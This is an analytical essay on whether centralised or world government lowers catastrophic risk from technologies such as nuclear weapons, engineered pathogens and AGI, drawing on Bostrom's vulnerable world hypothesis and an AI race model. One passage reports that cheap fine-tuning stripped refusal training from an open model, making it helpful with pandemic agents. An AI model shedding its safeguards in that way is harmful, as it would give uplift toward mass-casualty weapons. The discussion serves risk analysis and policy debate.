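# Whether centralising political power reduces or increases catastrophic risk from advanced technology

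## What centralised power and catastrophic risk mean here

Centralisation means moving final decisions over a technology or a territory from several independent bodies to one. Since the invention of nuclear weapons, writers on politics and global risk have argued over whether global centralisation would make a technological catastrophe less likely. Supporters observe that nobody today can reliably stop a small group from misusing a dangerous technology, or stop rival states from arming against each other, and that one sufficiently powerful authority could do both. Opponents fear that the authority itself might come under bad leadership or make an enormous mistake, with no independent power left to correct it. The debate now also covers engineered pathogens and artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

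### From a treaty to a singleton

Forms of "centralisation" differ greatly in how much power they take from states. An objection to one can be irrelevant to another, so it helps to place them on a scale.

A treaty with inspections is at the low end of the scale. States keep their armies and laboratories but give up the right to do certain things unobserved. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, the nuclear states agreed to pursue disarmament, and inspectors monitor nuclear materials. Members keep the final decisions, which is why the disarmament commitment has achieved so little. According to the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a book chapter on dangerous technologies, the five recognised nuclear states together still held more than 13,000 warheads fifty years later. The Biological Weapons Convention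 of 1972 centralises even less power. It bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but nobody has the means to check whether its members comply.

A monopoly over one dangerous technology requires more centralisation. Most scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, favoured schemes such as the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear energy under international control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a global institution that would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, inspect as intrusively as necessary, and perhaps keep its own arsenal in case a state tried to break the ban. His milder proposal for biology would have laboratories order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of buying machines to make it themselves. In principle, a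 monopoly of this kind leaves all other powers, such as taxation and border control, unchanged, though an institution that alone held nuclear weapons would have influence well beyond its mandate.

Governments could also build a technology together and so control it from the start. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an AGI project run by a coalition of democratic countries. Votes would be fixed and weighted, and members would have to renegotiate the rules after a set number of years, as members of the satellite organisation Intelsat had to. This step is unusual because the project could become a world government in fact without anybody having founded one. If AGI led quickly to far more capable systems, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world. How likely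 that is depends on how fast the progress runs, how long it lasts and how little it relies on outsiders. Forethought calls the picture speculative. It thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government this way, because the company's own government could take it over. It also thinks a coalition would be harder for outsiders to restrain than a single state, because a coalition could contain the whole supply chain for advanced chips.

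A world government in the strict sense is a political body that has authority over all states and can enforce its decisions. It may be a federation or a dictatorship, and it may leave most matters to its members.

The far end of the scale is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. Bostrom also counts as an agency a population whose members have all come to share the same basic values, or who all follow one self-enforcing moral code. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton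 if independent space colonies lay within reach. The term therefore describes how secure the top position is and implies little about institutions. A singleton may contain many kinds of independent people and groups, as a liberal state does.

Further along this scale, the centre decides more matters and the arrangement becomes harder to undo, though the two need not increase together. States can leave a treaty, for example, but not a singleton, which no one can leave. The legal form is a poor guide to how much the centre decides or how hard the arrangement is to undo, since, as Bostrom concedes in the 2019 paper, a single superpower with no legal right to rule anyone else might be dominant enough to impose a safety scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency.

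### How bad, and compared with what

"Catastrophe" also needs a threshold. Bostrom sets it at any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (1.2 billion of the eight billion people now alive), or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and in the Great Depression world output fell by 15 per cent or less and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when the dangers of leaving the world as it is would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. For example, a person who prizes national sovereignty might well accept a world government if the alternative were a nuclear holocaust.

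This threshold counts only deaths and lost output, so a worldwide despotism that kept its subjects alive and working would never reach it, however long it lasted. One has to count that harm separately, because otherwise the definition would exclude the main argument against centralisation.

The baseline for judging centralisation is the present order, which Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. It has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, meaning it lacks a reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives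 vary widely. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. Scholars of international relations have long used "anarchy" for the absence of a ruler above states. Bostrom's term also covers disorder within states, such as the murders that still happen although every state forbids them.

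His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation gets sufficiently far out of this condition. He distinguishes four ways the devastation could come about.

- Type-1: a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that individuals or small groups devastate civilisation (his example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home).
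- Type-2a: a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it, as they would if whoever launched a nuclear attack first came through safely.
- Type-2b: a great many actors have incentives to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden risk, and its discoverers devastate civilisation by accident.

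Centralisation would help with some of these vulnerabilities more than others. Better policing mainly addresses Type-1, and better global governance mainly addresses Type-2a and Type-2b. For Type-0, Bostrom stipulates that the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had been perfectly coordinated, because they wrongly believed the benefits outweighed the harms. A world authority would presumably have made the same mistake.

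Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks the strength of this reason for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) proposes a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its extinction near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic condition. He thinks many disputes about existential risk come down to which hypothesis people believe. As Nielsen says, the two are not strict opposites. His concerns extinction and Bostrom's concerns a lower level of harm, so a person could consistently believe both, for example by expecting technology to kill two billion people but not the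 rest.

### The main texts

People who disagree about centralisation concede more to each other than one might expect. *What is a Singleton?*, which Bostrom wrote in 2005 and published in a philosophy journal in 2006, lists problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve: arms races, a wasteful rush to colonise space, a single winner who uses a technological lead to seize enormous resources, and evolutionary pressures that push towards a dystopia. Bostrom also warns of a bad singleton, in which "All the eggs are in one basket". He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind, but he meant this as a prediction, not a recommendation.

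Critics of world government usually have in mind Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", published in *Global Policy* in 2019. Bostrom argues that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require both far stronger preventive policing and far stronger global governance. He grants that a world government could be a single point of failure, a part whose failure brings down the whole because nothing else can take its place. He gives no overall verdict, and claims only that the hypothesis adds one reason for stronger policing and governance.

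*Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments*, a LessWrong post from 2011 or later, compares the existential risk that a world government, or singleton, would remove with the risk it would add in the form of tyranny. The writer accepts most of the benefits: the risk of nuclear war would fade, pandemics would meet one global strategy, and workable rules for synthetic biology and AI would become at least conceivable. But the risk of a stable tyranny equipped with mass surveillance would grow. The writer calls a singleton "acceptable" if it is at least as good as any developed democracy today, and adds that showing an openly run world government is less likely to turn tyrannical than a secretive one matters only if openness changes the result of the comparison with having no world government. One commenter doubted the benefits, because conflicts between states might become conflicts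 between interest groups inside one state, and a world government would inherit every internal fault of existing governments.

The most sustained attack comes from Duettmann, Miller and Peterson (2022), in *Gaming the future*. Allison Duettmann heads the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies, which published the book; Christine Peterson co-founded it, and Mark Miller works at the software company Agoric. *Defend Against Physical Threats* is the book's seventh chapter, and it describes two traps. The first, "small kills all", is much the same as Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, and the three authors take it just as seriously. The second is the single point of failure that people might create in trying to escape the first. Their case for the second trap has five links:

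- selection: great power attracts competitors for it, and the greater the power, the less likely it is that all of them have good intentions;
- capture: if good people do reach the top, bad ones will try to take the position from them;
- extortion: outsiders can threaten the individuals who make up the authority;
- collective suicide: if the one power destroys itself, it may take civilisation with it, a warning that the authors credit to the economist Robin Hanson;
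- first strike: states that fear the coming authority may attack before it is complete.

The links are fallbacks more than a chain, because each applies even if somebody has solved the problem before it. A defender of world government who refutes one therefore still faces the others. The last is about the process of creating a central authority and would apply even if the authority itself were perfect. In a simplified revision posted on LessWrong in October 2024, Duettmann criticises solutions that centralise the capacity for violence "without checks and balances", which leaves room for some of the lower steps on the scale.

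### How separate failures combine

Some of the disagreement is about which of two calculations applies. Suppose there are n actors, each with the same probability p of failing over some period, and that the failures are independent.

In the first sum, any one actor can ruin everyone. If each of n actors fails with probability p, all of them avoid failure with probability (1 − p)^n, so the risk of ruin is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1 per cent chance each, five actors create a risk of about 4.9 per cent and a hundred create a risk of about 63 per cent. As Bostrom points out, the risk tends towards certainty as the number of actors grows. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If the share were exactly one in a million, the risk would again be about 63 per cent once a million people had the means of destruction.

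In the second calculation, catastrophe happens only if all the actors fail, because any survivor can rescue, replace or at least outlast the others. The risk is then p^n, which for the same five actors is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion.

With a single actor, both formulas give 1 per cent. Going from five powers to one therefore cuts the first risk by about four-fifths and multiplies the second by a hundred million. The first formula fits a pathogen that any one laboratory could release. The second fits government getting worse, where other states can still offer refuge and an example.

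Both results assume that the powers fail independently, and the second is much more sensitive to that assumption. Suppose that a common cause, such as a global ideology or a flaw in software that all five powers use, has a one in a thousand chance of making all five fail together. The risk that all fail is then at least one in a thousand, which is ten million times the earlier figure. If the five always failed together, both probabilities would equal p, and the number of powers would make no difference.

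The hundred million can also mislead, because a world of five powers runs both kinds of risk at once. On the figures above, those risks are 4.9 per cent and practically nothing. One authority that took the dangerous means away from everybody else would run a 1 per cent risk of each kind, just under 2 per cent in all. On these invented numbers, centralisation carries less total risk until the authority's own chance of going bad rises to nearly 4 per cent. Selection, capture and extortion are all reasons to think that chance would be higher for a world authority than for an ordinary state.

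## How one authority might prevent mass destruction by small groups

The argument from misuse starts with the prediction that individuals or small teams will eventually be able to afford the means of mass destruction. A few people would use them whatever the consequences for themselves, so the threat of punishment would not stop everybody. Ordinary policing would catch many plotters, but a single successful plot could be a catastrophe, so prevention would have to be nearly perfect. Because a plot can begin anywhere, this would have to be true in every country, and only an authority above all countries could guarantee that.

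### Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom illustrates the prediction with an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

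In his account, secrecy fails first. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. If the American government closed the physics departments, the expelled students would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. Confiscating the materials would also fail, because no civilisation can do without metal and people would hide their batteries and glass. In the optimistic version, governments resort to constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions after losing several cities. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can make a bomb any more.

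The danger from small groups depends largely on how hard the weapon is to make and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years.

The people Nick Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one, need not have anything else in common. Some would act out of ideological hatred or a wish for revenge, others because of a delusion or just to see what would happen. Bostrom argues that among billions of people, somebody is willing to do almost anything, however self-defeating. If one person in a million belongs to this group, the world has about 8,000 of them, nearly all harmless today because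 they lack the means.

Bostrom expects efforts to shrink this group to reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows whether the next dangerous technology would let one person kill a million people or everybody alive, and he treats each order of magnitude in between as about equally likely. Halving the number of would-be destroyers covers only a small part of that range, so he estimates that it would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. By the same reasoning, a police force that stopped nine plotters in ten would cover one order of magnitude out of about four, and so remove roughly a quarter of the risk.

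### How near to perfect policing would have to come

Suppose about one in eighty of those 8,000 people makes a serious attempt each year. That is 100 attempts a year, or 10,000 over a century. If each has the same independent chance q of succeeding, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − q)^10,000. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, q can be no more than about one in 95,000.

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes in a century | Chance of no success |
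|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | practically nil |
| 99.9% | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | 90% |

An "attempt" here means a plot that would have succeeded if the police had not intervened. If 99 plotters in 100 would have failed anyway, the police could miss one plotter in 950 and still meet the target. Scarce materials and difficult laboratory work therefore lower the share of plotters the police must stop, as would a vaccine good enough to make most attacks minor.

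No police force is known to have come close to missing only one attempt in 95,000. Murders happen even in prisons, which watch their inmates far more closely than states watch their citizens. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover American investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. These comparisons are imperfect, because a government would put more effort into saving civilisation than any has put into stopping murder. But it would be hard to tell whether the extra effort had worked. Even a force that had stopped every attempt would need a record of about 285,000 attempts before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than one in 95,000. At 100 attempts a year, that would take more than 2,800 years. Mock attacks could shorten the wait if the testers were as inventive as the real plotters.

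Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes suspicious ones to officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. False alarms look like a bigger obstacle than money. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would face 800,000 false alarms daily and a real plot about twice a week. They could respond by arresting people on weak evidence. Bostrom thinks that if a few major cities had been destroyed, the public might well support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

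A single gap in coverage can undo all this. Suppose that surveillance is perfect except in one state with 1 per cent of the world's population, whose police stop nine attempts in ten. If plotters are spread evenly, there is one attempt a year in that state, and the chance of a century without a successful attempt is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. In practice the odds would be worse, because plotters would move there. Bostrom therefore calls it unacceptable for even one state to stay outside the system when a single release of a pathogen could kill billions. He compares a state that refused out of respect for its citizens' privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Each state could still do its own policing, but the argument requires a central authority with the power to make every state do it.

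Bostrom's argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns, and he does not propose to build the Panopticon now. He would begin with narrower measures, such as background checks and monitoring for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and stricter checks on who buys biotechnology supplies. Screening staff would help most in the first years after a dangerous discovery, when only trained people with special equipment could use it. He warns that such measures cover only some technologies and may not protect anyone for long.

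Bostrom is less willing to wait for a specific danger before preparing the stronger measures, because a surveillance system would take years to build and there might be only days or hours of warning if, say, a blogger explained how anybody could misuse a newly published result. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom accepts that this has a real drawback, since any successor who wanted to rule as a tyrant would have the system ready to use.

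### A libertarian's argument against liberty

Michael Huemer (2020), a libertarian philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Case for Tyranny* without relying on any particular weapon. He argues that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and that almost any tool that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues long enough, he says, one person will be able to destroy everything, cheaply and easily, and among eight billion people somebody will do it the next day. He also calculates that if humanity would otherwise last a million years at its present size, about 100 trillion people would live, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

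Huemer looks for a solution that a libertarian could accept. Restricting only the most dangerous technologies has worked so far because there are few of them, but he doubts that anyone could identify all the future ones in time. He also expects attackers to beat defenders, because destroying things is cheaper than protecting them. His example is from the Cold War, when the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that the United States would answer a missile shield by building more missiles. That leaves monitoring everybody all the time, especially government officials. Huemer dislikes this option so much that he leaves the last item on his list of solutions blank and asks his readers to fill it in.

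None of their suggestions quite does so. One reader objected that states have been the most effective at destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but replied that this point didn't address the threat from crazy individuals. Another wanted to make manufacturers liable for the misuse of their products, so that they would investigate their customers. That might work for guns, but liability doesn't work when the disaster leaves nobody to sue. A third challenged his remark that the communist states, where everyone feared the police, had very little crime. This reader's parents had travelled there and seen almost no violence, but a great deal of bribery and theft of state property. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the doubts about near-perfect policing, because people in a heavily watched society still broke the law whenever enough of them, including the watchers, gained by it.

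The weakest part of Huemer's argument is the extrapolation. He does not say when one person will be able to destroy everything, and his case against defence rests on a few examples and a general rule that may not hold for every technology.

### Whether individuals are gaining the means

Robin Hanson (2018), in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts warnings that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking, and says he had yet to see a data series that showed this for any of them. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons. The index rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but lethality per dollar was about the same for the AK-47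 rifle and the nuclear bomb, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

The missing trend matters because Bostrom ties the strength of his conclusion to the probability that the world is vulnerable, but it is not decisive. A per-dollar figure counts the builder's spending, which thieves avoid, as one of Hanson's readers pointed out. Past trends are also a poor guide to sudden discoveries. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who called himself an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

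The current worry is mostly about biology, and especially that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, might give beginners the expertise they lack. LLMs already outperform experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether this helps people at the laboratory bench. With 153 participants, it is the largest public randomised trial on the question. The few earlier hands-on studies were mostly tiny or short. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before they knew who had used an LLM, and independent judges assessed the work. On the main outcome, novices with LLMs did not do significantly better than novices without them. An estimate the researchers had not planned in advance leaned towards a modest benefit, but that is weaker evidence.

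This study counts against the claim that a chatbot could already turn anybody into a bioweapons maker. It is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026, which are considerably stronger than those of mid-2025. It also measured typical novices, whereas the argument from misuse is about the few most capable and determined people among thousands.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the danger lies in powerful knowledge itself, whoever or whatever holds it. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task.) He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. If there is, anyone who understands nature deeply enough may find it, and ASI could find it much sooner. The same understanding also brings benefits. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors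 and modern medicine as well as nuclear weapons. One of his candidates for such a recipe is mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Another is a simple home-made nuclear bomb. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, claimed to know a method so simple that he would not describe it, though plutonium and enriched uranium remain hard to get.

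Nielsen thinks that training AI systems to refuse dangerous requests gives only temporary protection. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. On this view, a world authority would have to control who may learn certain things, which is a much wider power than inspecting laboratories. Nielsen does not ask for such an authority. He would rather strengthen institutions and defences outside the AI companies, though he admits that he cannot see a complete path to safety. His example of mirror bacteria shows that voluntary restraint sometimes works, since many of the scientists involved publicly abandoned the research. Their restraint would not stop someone intent on mass destruction, but it may delay the discovery of how to make the bacteria.

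### Surveillance or antidotes

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that universal surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent catastrophe from a dangerous technology. Good vaccines, better protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system could also defeat an engineered pandemic. If every dangerous invention has such a defence, faster progress on many fronts shortens the time people face the danger without it. Surveillance would not be enough because a government that could watch everybody would not necessarily use that power to stop pandemics, and might even create them to stay in control.

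In the discussion under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one critic replied that Bostrom's conclusion follows from his assumptions, because he is discussing a technology that devastates civilisation by default, which already implies that protective equipment will not save it. Another pointed out that discovering an antidote is different from deploying it. The weapon may need to be used only once, while the protection has to reach people everywhere and keep working. Moderna, for example, designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. The author answered that an invention counts as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both arrive together.

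By that point each side had made its conclusion true by definition. Bostrom's argument made surveillance necessary by assuming that nothing else can work, and the essay counted only sufficient defences as antidotes. The remaining question is a factual one about each technology. The essay has the stronger case on whether surveillance is necessary, since nobody has shown that engineered pathogens, for example, are beyond the reach of better vaccines and air filters, and even a partial defence would bring down the impossible figure of one in 95,000. But the essay's confident prediction that progress will deliver the cure in time is no better supported than Bostrom's fear that it will not.

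The author accepts that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could do some good, but warns that not everyone would obey. A ban on using lasers to enrich uranium would stop companies that want fuel for power stations, but would do much less to stop North Korea. An authority strong enough to enforce the ban everywhere would solve that particular problem, but it would be much more powerful than the moderate arrangement the author has in mind.

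### A cult and a superpower

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began in 1987, is the usual example of a small group that wanted to cause a catastrophe. By the mid-1990s it had attracted more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training. According to Nielsen, its leaders turned from predicting the apocalypse to trying to bring it about after they failed to win political power in 1990. They started chemical, biological and missile programmes and bought an Australian sheep station to prospect for uranium. The historian Charles Townshend writes that police eventually found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. Yet the cult's attacks killed dozens at most, and its biological weapons are not known to have killed anybody.

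The case supports the argument from misuse in that the police did not prevent Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway, even though the cult had released sarin in the city of Matsumoto about nine months earlier, in June 1994, killing several people. In other respects it fits the argument poorly. The cult had money, scientists and years to work, but could not make its biological weapons effective. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members after the subway attack, even doubted that they wanted to end the world. He concluded that they expected other people to start a nuclear war, and expected to survive it and hold power in Japan. If he is right, Aum's members are not part of the apocalyptic residual, although they are its best-known example.

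The Soviet Union had far greater means. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, working on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

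A simple model of biological risk that Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson published in 2020 helps explain the contrast. An attacker has to complete a chain of steps, from the idea through development and testing to escaping detection and scaling up, and resources help at each step. If there are ten steps, an amateur team with a 50 per cent chance at each will complete the chain about once in a thousand tries, while a state programme with a 90 per cent chance at each will complete it about one time in three. One such programme is then as dangerous as about 350 amateur teams, if all are equally willing to use the result. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that a few powerful actors currently pose more of the risk than many weak ones, but accept that this could change if technology made the steps much easier.

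Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk, goes further and argues that large institutions such as militaries, fossil fuel companies and big technology firms create most of the danger, since hardly anyone else has the resources. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) warn that an authoritarian state could take over the surveillance system Bostrom describes, and they want a wider public to decide whether that risk is worth taking.

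For dangerous states, Bostrom relies on global inspections instead of the Panopticon. To inspect the Soviet Union, an authority would have had to force its way into the laboratories of a nuclear superpower. Making everyone wear a surveillance tag around their neck would have helped little, because the officers watching Biopreparat's scientists would have worked for the same government as the scientists.

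## How one authority might end dangerous races between rivals

Even a government that knows everything its citizens do might risk everybody's lives if it fears that a rival is about to overtake it. In a race, each side gives up safety for speed, so together they can cause a disaster that they all want to avoid. A single authority would have no rival to beat, so it could take as long over safety as it liked.

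The Manhattan Project came close to facing such a choice. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what the project's leaders would have done if the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance that the explosion would end all life on Earth, and settling the matter would have taken another ten years. They would presumably have wanted the whole world to wait. But they would have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk, so they might have gone ahead with the test.

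### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race to create the first powerful AI. The model also fits other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever develops them first.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is large, a skilled team usually wins however careful it is, while if µ is close to zero, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins.

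Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 1 if its own AI works;
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it;
- 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The three authors thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won one race in n anyway,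 and those victories are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams go on lowering their safety until the gain equals the cost:

s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

This holds as long as µ is less than en. If µ is larger, every team chooses total safety.

Suppose five teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, all start at s = 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 20 to about 21 per cent. The better chance of winning raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, while the added risk of disaster lowers it by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, so the team makes the cut, and so do the others. They stop at s = 0.2, where the gain and the loss are both 0.002. The risk of disaster is then 80 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.04, compared with 0.2 if all five had stayed at total safety. No team can improve its payoff by being more careful on its own.

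Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

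In every column of the table, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Teams without this information have neither reason to hurry.

More teams usually make a race more dangerous, but they make it safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

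The formulas don't cover a single team, but such a team would have no rival to outrun and would choose total safety. Merging the teams would therefore cut the risk from 50 per cent to zero in the worst two-team race in which the teams have no information, at µ = 1. This is a very clear argument for a single authority, but it assumes that a team can achieve total safety whenever it wants. A real authority could be wrong about what was safe, as the well-coordinated people in Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability are.

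The model also supports a milder remedy than merging teams, which is to reduce the enmity between them. When nobody knows any team's capability, the number of teams and their enmity affect the risk only through their product, en. Halving the enmity then has the same effect on risk as halving the number of teams, provided that at least two remain. In the first row of the table, two teams at half enmity take no risk, and both stay independent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims as well as merging teams.

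The model leaves out a good deal, some of which the paper lists. It assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that no team hates a rival enough to prefer a disaster to the rival's success. It doesn't cover teams that have only rough estimates of each other's strength. Nobody steals, sabotages or attacks, and the people who would die in the disaster have no say unless they belong to a team. The percentages are therefore useless as forecasts. The model can only indicate whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, and even that can reverse, as it does with the number of teams.

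### If one side slows down alone

Bostrom doubts that one actor's decision to be more careful does much good when the others still have strong incentives to go ahead. Armstrong and his co-authors do not work out this case, but it can be worked out from the rules of their model, and the result depends heavily on the number of rivals.

In the earlier case, where µ = 1, e = 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that publicly commits itself to total safety will almost never win. If one of five teams does this, the other four carry on as a four-team race, so the risk falls only from 80 to about 75 per cent.

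With two teams, the same promise reduces the total risk far more, from 50 per cent to about 12. The other team is now so likely to win that it has little to gain from cutting more corners, and its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. Even the careful team is better off than before, because it still wins a third of the time and its AI always works. But once its rival is taking more care, the careful team would do better still by secretly breaking the promise, and a rival who suspects this will not take more care.

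A company that pauses on its own will probably have little effect on a race with many competitors. If it has only one serious competitor, it might have a large effect, provided that the competitor can check that the pause is real. An authority above both companies could check this, but so could inspectors they both agreed on.

### A safe first strike and a worse global warming

The AI race is an example of Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerability, where the danger comes from the incentives of a few powerful actors. His main example is nuclear weapons. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a fairly secure second-strike force, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive an attack for them to retaliate. Missile submarines helped most, since an attacker could not expect to find them all. Before then, American war plans had favoured striking first in a crisis much more.

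Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear technology is slightly different. Submarines are easy to track, each explosion destroys warheads over a wider area, and nobody can detect a launch in time to respond. Whoever attacks first destroys the other side and survives almost unharmed. Even a government that wants peace has to consider attacking, because it knows that its rival is considering it too. This is an extreme form of the security dilemma.

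He thinks an effective global authority would make the solution trivial, because it could forbid every state from using the technology destructively. More surveillance within each state could even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

For the Type-2b vulnerability, where many small harms add up, Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that the world faces 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3. He also considers an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the population. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, this would help only if the saving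 were between 1 and 2 per cent.

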